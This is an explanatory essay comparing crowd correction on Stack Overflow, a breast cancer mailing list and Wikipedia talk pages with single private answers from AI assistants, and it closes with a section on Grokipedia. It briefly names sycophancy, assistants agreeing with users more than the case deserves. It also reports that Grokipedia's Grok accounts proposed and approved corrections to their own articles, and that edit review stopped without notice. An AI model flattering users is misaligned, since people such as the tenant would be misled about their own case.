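# Restoring peer correction when one AI assistant replaces a crowd of commenters

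## What changes when one assistant answers instead of a crowd?

Peer correction happens when other readers or contributors correct an answer where the person who asked can see it. Online forums made it routine. On help forums and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers solve one another's problems, people post several replies to a question, and any reader can object below a reply. Many people now take the same questions to an assistant, an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok that answers directly. An assistant usually gives one answer in a private window, so only the person who asked has a chance to notice if it is wrong.

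### One question, asked twice

A tenant in Davis, California, might move out after three years and find that the landlord has kept $900 of the deposit to repaint the walls. According to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, a landlord may deduct the cost of repairing damage but not normal wear and tear, and has 21 days to return the money or send an itemised statement of deductions. The guide doesn't give a lifespan for a coat of paint, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the landlord may keep the $900.

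The tenant first tries a housing forum. A landlord replies that deposits are meant to cover repainting between tenants. Another member calls it wear and tear and tells the tenant to demand the full sum. Someone replies to the landlord with the local rule, a City of Davis guideline (2026) under which the share of a paint job that a landlord can charge shrinks with the length of the stay and is typically nothing after two years. Another member doubts this, and could cite a Los Angeles Times column (2000) which advised a California landlord that paint should last more than two and a half years, so the departing tenant could owe part of the cost. A reader then asks whether the walls were damaged, and the tenant admits that a child drew on one of them in marker pen. Votes move the wear-and-tear reply to the top, and its author edits it to make an exception for the marked wall and add the 21-day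 deadline. A year later, another tenant searches for the same question and finds the page.

Real threads often go worse than this one, and commenters miss some of the bad advice they read.

Now the tenant asks an assistant instead. Within seconds, it explains wear and tear, mentions the 21 days and offers to draft a letter to the landlord. Its reply may well be better than any single reply in the thread. But it might omit the Davis guideline and tell the tenant that the landlord can charge for the paint's remaining life. Or the tenant might not mention the marker pen, and the assistant might promise a full refund. Either way, the tenant sees a fluent, reasonable paragraph and no other replies that could correct it.

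### Five things the crowd did

The people in the thread suggested alternatives, pointed out errors, corrected the tenant's own account, showed how much they disagreed, and left a public record. An assistant does some of these things much better than others.

One assistant can supply alternatives, though it seldom does so unprompted. A language model chooses among likely continuations with some randomness as it builds a reply, so it may answer the same question differently if asked again. Each answer is a sample, and samples whose main answers disagree are divergent samples. If the question about the deposit were asked ten times, perhaps eight samples would favour the tenant and two would let the landlord charge something. A tenant who asks once sees only one of them. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, describes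 the same thing in software teams, where five colleagues each ask an AI agent the same question and get five slightly different answers. Nobody compares the five. Even if somebody did, samples from one model could all repeat the same mistake, which is less likely with ten strangers who have rented from ten different landlords.

The tenant loses most by having no one else to flag errors. In the thread, another commenter pointed out the faulty reply without being asked. An assistant will reconsider its answer if the tenant pushes back, but the tenant first has to suspect a mistake, which the commenter had done for them. Programmers have some protection against overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong, because they can run the code and see it fail. When Stack Overflow (2026) asked developers in its annual survey how far they trust AI output, the most common response,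 from 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. The tenant has no comparable test short of writing to the landlord or going to small claims court.

The comparison is closer when it comes to checking the tenant's own account. An assistant can ask how long the tenancy lasted and what state the walls were in, perhaps more carefully than a forum member in a hurry. But it hears only from the tenant, who wants the money. A forum thread on deposits is likely to attract a landlord or two, who know what tenants leave out. Assistants also tend to agree with or approve of the user more than the case deserves, a weakness called sycophancy, and a tenant who calls the landlord a thief encourages it.

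The forum showed how divided people were without anyone intending it to. The tenant saw two rival replies, a vote count and an unresolved argument in the comments, and could tell that a judge might go either way. Votes are a crude gauge, since they measure what readers liked. A good assistant will say that the law on paint is a grey area, but the tenant can't tell whether that reflects a real split among people who know the subject or just a habit of cautious phrasing.

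The public record disappears almost completely. KIberblick points out that on Stack Overflow, a person with the same problem two years later found the answer along with comments, objections and perhaps a note that the fix had stopped working from version 3 on. An answer in a chat window stays in one person's history, so the next tenant in the same building starts from nothing. If Davis revises its guideline, nobody will go back to correct the old chat, as someone might with an old thread.

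### What the asker gains

People still have good reasons to switch to assistants. The tenant has a letter to write and may not want to wait days for strangers to reply, and some questions posted online never get a reply. *How did the Emergence of ChatGPT Impact Stack Overflow?* (Staegemann, Rizun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies of the site and noted the advantages of quick replies and fewer unanswered questions, and also that asking a machine doesn't expose one's ignorance to other people. For the tenant, it also avoids a public post about the deposit that the landlord could read.

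Forums could also be unpleasant or useless to newcomers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, from a newsletter for software engineers, says that criticism of the site's moderation grew sharper in 2018 and that beginners struggled to post a question without a moderator closing it at once. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, relays a figure from Wikipedia's article on Stack Overflow that 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. The figure is third-hand and combines quite different experiences. Still, it is a fairer baseline than the tidy thread about the deposit, because people whose questions were closed or went unanswered had no peer correction to lose.

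### How far the shift has gone

Stack Overflow offers the best measurements, because anyone can count its questions. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from whatever else was happening to the site, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared its weekly posts with those on four sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The data ran from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

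Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change on Stack Overflow and subtracts the change on the comparison sites, so that holidays and slumps common to all of them cancel out. They fitted this equation:

log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = α*ₚ* + λ*ₜ* + β × treated + error

Here α*ₚ* accounts for each site's usual size, and λ*ₜ* accounts for anything that affected every site in a given week. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the change specific to Stack Overflow. The estimate for β was −0.163, or 15% fewer posts (1 − e^−0.163) on average over the six months. The gap widened week by week and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. The raw number of weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000.

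del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites as well. The design depends on all five sites having moved in parallel beforehand, and the result survived when the researchers allowed each site its own trend. They could not extend the comparison past mid-2023. By then capable models had spread to Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer showed what a forum without AI competition would look like.

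The drop in posting doesn't seem to be limited to trivial questions, because the share of badly rated posts stayed flat. Neha Sharma and Simin Li grouped posts by how new their topics were. They found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, while questions combining technical topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. The two findings are compatible, since a question on a familiar topic can still be a good one. The deposit question is on a familiar topic, as thousands of tenants have asked it before.

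It also matters who left, because high-reputation users are the people best able to spot a plausible answer that is wrong. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell among users at every level of experience, least among first-time posters, and that experienced and expert users cut back on answers more than on questions. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland later tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

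Since then the volume of new questions has all but vanished. KIberblick took these counts from Stack Overflow's public database in October 2026:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly figures depend on when the database is queried. In August, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by October the database showed 1,175 for that month. The database omits deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall is probably steeper than the table shows.

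AI explains only part of the decline, since the number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the site's policy on AI content also affected the numbers. No study with comparison sites covers the years when most of the remaining questions disappeared, so the assistants' share of that later fall is a matter of judgement, though it seems likely to be large. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

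The number of new questions doesn't measure how much people read the old threads, which are still available. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents reported visiting the site less for simple questions, but 16% reported visiting more to check the sources of AI answers. The company's senior vice president of community relied on this continued use in a reply to articles declaring the site dead, reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), and described the site as a place where people still challenge assumptions and compare approaches. Some peer correction therefore survives, but only for problems old enough to have a thread. With under a thousand new questions a month, the archive will cover less and less of what programmers use.

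Programming forums may be an extreme case. Staegemann and colleagues observe that many Stack Overflow users only wanted the quickest fix, whereas Reddit users also come for the company of other members. A housing forum for aggrieved tenants might therefore lose less of its activity. But programming is a fairly small part of what people use assistants for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing, categories that cover the tenant's question. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). If only one in a hundred of them asked for advice in a given week, that would make 12 million questions, compared with the 207,169 that programmers posted on Stack Overflow in its busiest month.

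### Three proposed remedies

Each remedy addresses a different part of the loss. One is to show the user several sampled answers, especially ones that disagree, so that the tenant sees both "no charge" and "part of the cost" before settling on either. Another is to show the user objections from a critic model, which is prompted or trained to find faults in another model's answer. A third is to let other people attach corrections to AI answers, as in Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write and rate short corrections that can appear under a post. Because a private chat has no other readers, this third remedy first needs a way to give other people access.

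## How often do forum commenters catch wrong advice?

How much the tenant loses by skipping the forum depends on how often other members would have caught a bad answer. Few researchers have measured this directly, because it requires reading thousands of posts and deciding which are wrong. The best evidence comes from a mailing list for people with breast cancer, where members caught most errors within hours, and from Stack Overflow, where users caught errors much less consistently.

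### A mailing list that corrected itself

In *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list*, Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006) examined whether patients could correct one another without a moderator. The list had about 500 members, including patients, their families and friends, and a few health professionals. Every member received every message by email.

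The researchers read all 4,600 messages from 1 January to 23 April 2005. A general practitioner picked out 32 statements that might be false or misleading, and a general internist and a breast cancer surgeon checked them against the medical literature. Ten were false or misleading, equal to 0.22% of all messages. Other members corrected seven of the ten, on average 4 hours and 33 minutes after the message appeared. The slowest correction took just over nine hours.

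Ten errors are too few to pin down a rate, and seven out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The researchers also excluded anything a member phrased as a question or an opinion ("I believe that…"), and a lot of bad advice comes in that form. Only one doctor did the initial screening, so some errors may have been missed. Esquivel and colleagues cite an earlier study that judged about 6% of posts on an epilepsy forum to be objectively inaccurate, and another that found members of a 1990s list on hand and arm pain rarely questioned one another's conclusions. In a letter to the same journal, *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, Dhatariya (2006) objected that breast cancer is common and gets a lot of media attention, and reported finding vast ignorance online about rarer conditions. That evidence was anecdotal, but the objection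 is plausible because a correction needs somebody on the list who knows the answer.

The list depended on a small group of regulars who read nearly everything. The members who posted or corrected the false statements ranked, on average, in the top 1.6% by number of messages, and one person supplied three of the seven corrections, all three about drug expiry. Three of the correctors had also posted errors, so the list didn't divide neatly into experts and amateurs.

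### Objections on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a correction usually takes two steps. A reader writes a comment below the answer, and then the author or another member edits the answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow*, sorted a random 3,000 of the site's 32 million comments on answers by hand. They found that 17.3% pointed out a weakness, such as a flaw, a coding error or an outdated method, and about as many offered praise. Another 5.1% supplied a correction. They didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so these figures can't show how many wrong answers received no objection.

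Two other studies suggest that the number is large. Much the same team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked up every answer that mentioned an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet protocols. Newer documents had replaced the RFCs in 10,793 answers, and members had updated only 611 of those answers, or 5.7%. An answer can cite an old RFC and still be right, so not all of the rest were wrong. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, ran a code scanner over answers in the programming languages C and C++. It flagged security weaknesses in 30,254 pieces of code, and nobody had revised 80.6% of those pieces. Scanners raise false alarms, but a programmer in a hurry is likely to miss a weakness that doesn't stop the code from running.

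When readers object, they often do so quickly. In a study of obsolete answers, Zhang and colleagues searched comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated" and found 52,177 threads in which someone seemed to be calling an answer obsolete. In 58.4% of them, the objection came within 24 hours of the answer, which suggests the advice was already out of date when it was posted. In one thread, a commenter objected within two minutes and the author fixed the answer.

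Other mistakes stand for months or years. *Towards Better Answers* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from August 2014 whose code would loop forever for anyone with more than 100 items to list. Nobody pointed this out until July 2015, after thousands of visits. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) describes an answer from January 2011 that relied on a module later versions of Python abandoned. A commenter named the replacement in December 2018, and someone edited the answer in September 2022.

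Zhang and colleagues found that 55.2% of the objections about obsolete answers came from people who had neither asked the question nor written the answer, mostly passers-by who had never taken part in the thread before. The asker made 20.5% of the objections and the answerer 24.3%.

### From objection to edit

Researchers disagree widely about how often an objection leads to a better answer, mainly because they have counted different things.

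| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Soni and Nadi (2019) | Answers that someone edited after a comment | 4.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on comments | Answers with comments that someone edited after a comment | At most 14.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on obsolete answers | Answers flagged as obsolete that someone then updated | 20.5% |
| Sheikhaei and colleagues (2023) | Comments requesting an update that someone addressed within a year | 63.5% |

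The lowest figure, 4.6%, is probably too low. In *Analyzing Comment-induced Updates on Stack Overflow*, Soni and Nadi used software to match comments to edits, mainly by checking whether a code term in the comment had appeared in or vanished from the answer. This method misses comments that explain a problem in plain words. In *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes*, Tang and Nadi (2020) acknowledge that the earlier software made most of its mistakes when deciding whether people had ignored a comment that deserved an edit. According to Mai and colleagues, when Tang and Nadi hand-checked an improved version, it found only 32% of the real matches. Later papers also describe the figure differently. Mai and colleagues treat the 4.6% as a share of answers, while Shanto and colleagues give about 5% as the share of improvement requests that led to an edit.

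The 14.1% has a different problem, because its denominator includes answers whose only comments were thanks or jokes. Zhang and colleagues also relied on the dates of each answer's last edit and latest comment, so they may have missed authors who fixed a mistake and then received a thank-you. But 61.9% of the answers with comments had never been edited, so even a perfect method could not have produced a figure above 38.1%.

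Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang, in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, avoided these problems by reading all 1,221 comments on 384 answers. About half of the comments pointed out a problem or asked for more detail. Members addressed 55.3% of these requests within 24 hours, but 36.5% were still open after a year. Of the requests that nobody addressed on the first day, about 82% were still open a year later. This seems the fairest picture of what happens to a reasonable objection, although some requests asked only for a fuller explanation, which is easier to give than a correction.

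The first day matters so much because the author is still around. Authors later lose interest or change fields. Mai and colleagues quote one author's reply to a commenter who had found an outdated answer: "I honestly would, but I don't have the time." Other people can step in, but Stack Overflow makes this harder than Wikipedia does. Members need 50 reputation points to comment anywhere and 2,000 to edit someone else's answer directly. Anyone with fewer than 2,000 must suggest an edit and wait for reviewers. Zhang and colleagues found a case in which reviewers rejected an edit and told the person who suggested it to write a comment instead, although the site's guidelines discourage suggesting corrections in comments.

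Some ignored objections would have been easy to act on. Mai and colleagues had a language model make the changes suggested in 50 unaddressed comments and submitted the edits to the site, whose maintainers accepted 21 of them.

An unedited answer doesn't mislead every reader, because the correction is still in the comments below it. In the study of obsolete answers, 44.8% of the objections included an up-to-date solution. But readers have to look for it, because Stack Overflow shows only five comments below an answer by default. It ranks comments by votes, and 87% have none, so the ranking can't sort most of them. *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers* (2021) reports 4.4 million comments hidden this way. In *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, Bappon, Mondal and colleagues (2026) show an answer that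 recommends replacing outdated code. A commenter pointed out that the replacement was outdated too, but the answer went unchanged for years.

### What bystanders learn

A public correction can also help people who only came to read. Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga study observed correction, in which people change their beliefs after seeing someone else corrected. In *See Something, Say Something* (2018), they showed people a simulated Facebook feed with false information about the Zika virus. Some participants also saw accurate news stories that other users had posted in reply, and others saw similar stories that an algorithm had selected. Both corrections reduced false beliefs about equally, including among people inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

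A correction from an ordinary commenter may not change readers' minds, however. In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2017), Vraga and Bode found that a single correction from another user did not reduce false beliefs, whereas one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. A commenter who links to the City of Davis guideline should therefore persuade more readers than one who just says that the landlord is wrong. These experiments also ensured that people saw the correction. On a real site, it might arrive late or appear where readers have to scroll to find it. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that delays and the surrounding comments can both weaken a correction's effect.

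### How threads fail

The figures on closed and ignored posts suggested that new users of Stack Overflow often got no answer. But *How Do I Refactor This?* (2021), a study of questions about restructuring code, found that most unanswered questions had still received comments, usually a link, a brief suggestion or a request for clarification. That might be enough for an experienced programmer, but a beginner may not know how to use a link to the documentation.

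Correcting a stranger on Stack Overflow earns no reputation points and can start an argument. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that hostile feedback may discourage people from contributing corrections, and a count of comments leaves out the objections that people decided not to post.

Forums use votes to rank replies, but early votes sway later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a randomised experiment on a social news site. They gave some comments an arbitrary upvote, gave others an arbitrary downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison. The upvote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to undo the downvotes, so a right answer has a fair chance of recovering from a bad start, but a wrong answer can keep the lead that an early upvote gives it. Attention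 can also be a poor guide to quality on the Chinese social network Weibo, where users attach corrections to posts. Fan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.068 between the quality of a correction and the likes, comments and reposts it attracted.

Sometimes the crowd endorses a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues describe an answer that the asker accepted in July 2010 and that reached a score of 376, despite a flaw that nobody explained in the comments until March 2013. That comment eventually scored 1,135, but for more than two and a half years readers had seen a flawed solution backed by votes and the asker's approval. A large crowd doesn't protect against correlated errors, because when many people share a mistake, their agreement is weak evidence of truth. On a forum full of tenants who want their deposits back, an over-optimistic answer could collect many votes before a landlord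 read it.

### More answers than checkers

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, moderators explained that people had posted thousands of these answers and that someone with relevant knowledge had to read each one closely to tell whether it was wrong. The volume had overwhelmed the volunteers who normally maintained the site's quality.

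The moderators also complained that ChatGPT was wrong too often, and models have improved enormously since then. The problem of volume doesn't depend on a particular model, though. Suppose that *N* answers arrive each day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and volunteers have time to read *C* answers and catch a share *d* of the errors in those they read. Then:

errors missed = *e* × (*N* − *d* × min(*N*, *C*))

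Suppose a site receives 5,000 answers a day, 10% of them wrong, and its volunteers can read 5,000 answers a day and catch 80% of the errors in them. They miss 100 errors a day. If the number of answers rises to 20,000 and nothing else changes, they miss 1,600. If the error rate also halved to 5%, they would still miss 800.

Before 2022, the effort of writing an answer kept *N* down. A plausible reply took perhaps twenty minutes to write and often less to check. ChatGPT cut the writing time to seconds but didn't shorten the checking. It also removed some of the clues readers had relied on, because a fluent, well-formatted reply no longer showed that its author had made an effort. With a private assistant, *C* is zero for everyone except the person who asked.

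### When correction works

Forum correction works best when enough people read an answer soon after it appears, at least one of them can tell it is wrong, that person has a visible place to object, and someone can still edit the answer. The breast cancer list didn't need editing because members got each correction in the same inbox as the mistake. Stack Overflow does need it, since many readers arrive from a search engine years later and may copy the code without opening the comments.

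The number of readers only roughly predicts whether one of them will know that the advice is wrong. The reply that left out the Davis guideline would look fine to almost anyone who had never rented in Davis. A small local housing group might catch the omission quickly, even if a much larger national forum never did.

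## How do Wikipedia editors correct one another on talk pages?

Wikipedia editors settle disagreements about a sentence on the article's talk page, a public discussion page. They have to agree on what readers will see because each article has only one current version, whereas on Stack Overflow a wrong answer and the comment correcting it can share a page for years. Almost anyone can take part, since most Wikipedia articles let readers make changes without first earning reputation points.

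### A week on the recession page

In July 2022, economists expected new US figures to show a second straight quarter of economic decline. Many people define a recession that way, but the Biden administration insisted there wasn't one. KSJD's *What is a recession?* (2022), an NPR report on a local station's site, describes the fight that followed over Wikipedia's article on recessions.

On Monday 25 July, a user added a sentence to the introduction: "Economists typically consider two consecutive quarters of falling GDP a recession." It had no citation, and nothing in the body of the article supported it. Registered editors removed it. Unregistered users kept adding similar sentences, while other people made changes that suited the administration's account. Editors removed those too.

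Wikipedians call this kind of removal a revert. It takes seconds, and the page's history keeps every version along with any reason the editor gave. An editor who reverts a sentence doesn't have to prove it false. Whoever wants the sentence has to find support for it, so a doubtful claim can stay out of the article while people argue. Reverting can also preserve mistakes already in the article. Ryan McGrady, a volunteer editor who followed the dispute from outside, told NPR that editors should lean towards the existing version of a contentious article until they agree on a change.

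The registered editors complained of political bias, but they also objected to the sourcing. McGrady explained that "economists typically consider" was a broad claim that needed good citations and had to appear in the body of the article before it went in the introduction. This narrowed the dispute to whether economists typically use the two-quarter rule, which editors could investigate without agreeing about President Biden or the state of the economy. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which the White House called the official scorekeeper, uses a different test that people of any party can look up: a significant decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

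Users changed the article more than 180 times that week, compared with 24 times earlier in 2022, according to Fortune (2022). That Wednesday, an administrator called Anarchyte restricted editing until 3 August to accounts that were at least four days old and had made ten edits elsewhere. This probably shut out some newcomers with good arguments, but it stopped people from winning the dispute just by editing fastest.

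Experienced editors then agreed to say in a new sentence that definitions vary between countries and scholars, and that two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP are "commonly used as a practical definition". The newcomers got the two-quarter rule into the introduction, but not the claim that economists typically rely on it.

Some news outlets passed off an old version of the page as the current one, so editors posted a notice in which they asked readers to compare any screenshot with the article. NPR had to update its report because the first version left out the edit that started the fight. Anyone could check these accounts against the page's history. When a tenant misremembers what an AI assistant said about a deposit, only the tenant can scroll back through the chat to check.

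### Calling in outsiders

When editors on a talk page can't agree, Wikipedia's policy on consensus recommends bringing in editors who have taken no part in the dispute, because they can offer fresh perspectives and may see middle ground that the participants can't. One way is a request for comment. An editor posts a neutral question on the talk page, and a bot adds it to lists that other volunteers follow. On the recession article, the question might be whether the introduction should give the two-quarter definition and, if so, who it should name as using that definition. People reply with a position and a reason, usually over about a month.

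Somebody outside the argument can then close the discussion. The closer reads the replies, weighs them against Wikipedia's policies instead of just counting votes, and summarizes what people agreed on. Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions says that a closer should typically be an experienced editor whom the community trusts, but needn't be an administrator. It adds that a closing statement gives later editors something to refer to when the topic comes up again. Forum threads rarely end like this. The tenant's thread about repainting stopped when people lost interest, and later readers had to judge for themselves who had won.

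A careful author working alone could have done much of what the editors did on the recession page, including looking up the sources and rewriting the sentence. But an author can't be an outsider to the argument, and few opponents would accept a verdict from someone who had argued for one side.

Outsiders willing to close discussions are in short supply. In May 2024, Wikipedia's noticeboard for closure requests carried a backlog warning. Im, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia*, analysed several years of requests for comment and interviewed people who often close them. They found that many requests would have benefited from a formal closure but never got one, and that the participants' interest and expertise were linked to the odds of closure. That link may not be causal, because a dull or badly framed question may put off both experts and closers. Some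 unclosed requests also need no verdict because everyone already agrees.

### Does arguing improve the article?

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi et al., 2017) is the best-known study of how the political mix of an article's editors relates to the article's quality. Shi and colleagues inferred editors' politics from the liberal and conservative articles each person had worked on. Balanced teams of committed liberals and conservatives produced better articles than one-sided teams or teams of moderates. The pattern appeared in articles on politics, social issues and science.

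Balanced teams also argued more on talk pages. Shi and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which breaks a correlation into a chain of smaller links. They found that a wider political mix goes with more intense debate, more varied information and heavier use of Wikipedia's policies, and that these go with higher quality. This is consistent with arguing making the articles better, but the model only estimates the strength of links that the researchers chose and can't show that they run in the assumed direction. A good article on a famous politician might attract editors from both parties because many people read it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational and that Wikipedia has only one version of each article, so nobody can see what a one-sided team would have written.

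They also tested whether a team can be too divided, by adding a squared term to their regression. In simplified form:

quality = *a* + *b* × polarisation + *c* × polarisation²

If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, quality rises with polarisation up to a point and then falls. Among the 5% most polarised teams, polarisation and quality had no statistically significant relationship. The benefit of disagreement may therefore not extend to pages edited by the most polarised teams.

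In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*, Kittur and Kraut (2008) tracked how articles changed over time, which partly controls for some topics being easier to write about than others. More editors meant better quality only when they coordinated their work, and without coordination extra editors did harm. When many people contributed, it helped to have a small core do most of the writing, but talk page discussion gave no such added benefit. Some of the harm may not come from the crowd, because a sudden news event can both attract editors and make the topic harder to write about, as happened with the recession article.

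De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, asked which disputes end constructively. They collected 7,425 talk page disagreements and found 201 that editors had escalated to mediation, in which a volunteer tries to help the two sides agree. They treated escalation as a sign that the conversation had failed, which matched their own reading in 25 of the 35 conversations they checked by hand. But Wikipedia accepts a dispute for mediation only after recent, extensive discussion, so a dispute that an editor abandoned after two rude replies would count as constructive. De Kock and Vlachos predicted escalation better by tracking how the language changed during a conversation than by averaging over the whole of it, though worsening language might be a symptom of a dispute that nobody could have settled.

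None of these studies randomly assigned editors to articles. Together they make it plausible that disagreement improves an article when editors have to argue from shared rules and somebody organises the work, but they give little idea of how large the improvement is.

### What the arguing costs

Talk page discussions can take a long time. In the winter of 2012–13, editors wrote more than 40,000 words about whether to capitalise the "I" in *Star Trek Into Darkness* before they agreed to do so. *There is No Deadline* (2012) tracked how talk page discussions grew and lists some that were still developing years after they began. The one on pi lasted 2,509 days, nearly seven years, and the one on the band Led Zeppelin lasted 2,560. These are extreme cases, and probably nobody was writing for much of that time. But talk pages have no deadline, and someone who asks about a rental deposit needs an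 answer before the landlord's deadline.

Long arguments favour people with time and patience. Wikipedia's consensus policy states that editors with good social and negotiating skills are more likely to succeed than uncivil ones. That is sensible for a volunteer project, but it means that a tactful editor can prevail over a ruder one who is right. Other editors leave, especially if they don't know how to defend an edit within Wikipedia's complicated rules. An apparent consensus on a talk page may therefore partly reflect who stayed until the end.

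In the worst case, persistent editors take over. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares several Wikipedias in closely related Balkan languages. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition, filled it with far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian edition, similar in size and age, largely avoided such a takeover. The study suggests that political division among the Serbian edition's editors helped, which fits what Shi and colleagues found, although comparing so few communities can't isolate a cause. The Croatian edition also had talk pages, but they were little use to blocked editors.

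Few readers ever open a talk page, but a successful objection changes the article itself, so even people who have never heard of talk pages benefit. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, a reader who skips the comments also misses the correction. Wikipedia editors can also tag an article or a single phrase to warn readers that its accuracy or neutrality is in dispute. Most readers still miss the reasoning, including any good arguments that other editors rejected.

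### An encyclopedia with one editor

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia as a rival to Wikipedia. The company's AI system, Grok, writes the articles and decides which changes to make. The site started with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million.

At first, readers could not edit Grokipedia. A few weeks later, a new version let them suggest edits, as The Verge's *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* reported. A reader highlights some text and fills in a form describing the change, with sources if they have them. Grok reviews the suggestion and makes the edit if it approves. If someone had proposed the recession sentence there, Grok would have accepted or refused it without registered editors arguing about it or outsiders coming in to settle the dispute.

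Grokipedia's review of suggested edits was extremely fast while it worked. In the early months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, later collected 225,496 suggested edits from the public logs of 34,519 pages. Almost all were factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5% of these before the spring. Automated accounts called "grok" and "Grok Editor" made 57.8% of all the suggestions. In those cases, xAI's system wrote the article, proposed the correction and decided whether to accept it. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions, so a few persistent people still did much of the work after the talk page was removed.

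The decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. Readers went on suggesting about 216 edits a week in the pages that DiResta and Robertson sampled, and by August 13,002 suggestions were waiting there. Several readers had pointed out that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June, an easy fact to check, but the SpaceX article still didn't include it. DiResta and Robertson submitted the same update as a test, and nothing happened. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stoppage and found no changes to the text. xAI didn't announce the stoppage, and contributors worked out on Reddit and X that it had happened.

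The logs were also an unreliable record of how Grok treats corrections. Each suggestion is linked to a specific passage, and a mass rewrite in March seems to have broken many of these links. The site then relabelled many accepted edits as rejected. Nine of the ten launch-week edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales are now listed as rejected, even though the article seems to include them.

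Grok has since resumed rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish technology report from 30 September.

### How good are Grokipedia's articles?

*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's first release drew heavily on Wikipedia but had longer articles and many more citations. The extra sources varied widely in quality, and some were conversations with Grok. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that Grokipedia had fewer citations per 1,000 words than Wikipedia, though its articles are so long that the total could still be higher. It also found that academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations. The study first compared 1,000 pairs of articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised heavily, then 200 pairs on core topics in September 2026.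 Grokipedia had the lower share of academic sources in 69% of the first set and 88% of the second.

The later check is valuable because Grokipedia has changed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that earlier studies all used version 0.1, whose articles were much wordier than version 0.2's. It also reports that Grokipedia's sourcing was weakest on political and controversial subjects, where Wikipedia's editors would probably argue most. This doesn't prove that the missing arguments caused the weaker sourcing. xAI also set out to apply a different standard for which sources to trust, and it might have chosen the same sources with human editors.

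In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta cites a figure from Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles rely on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. But *What did Elon change?* points out that ratings of source quality are incomplete and partly reflect Wikipedia's own norms, so Wikipedia is bound to do well on them.

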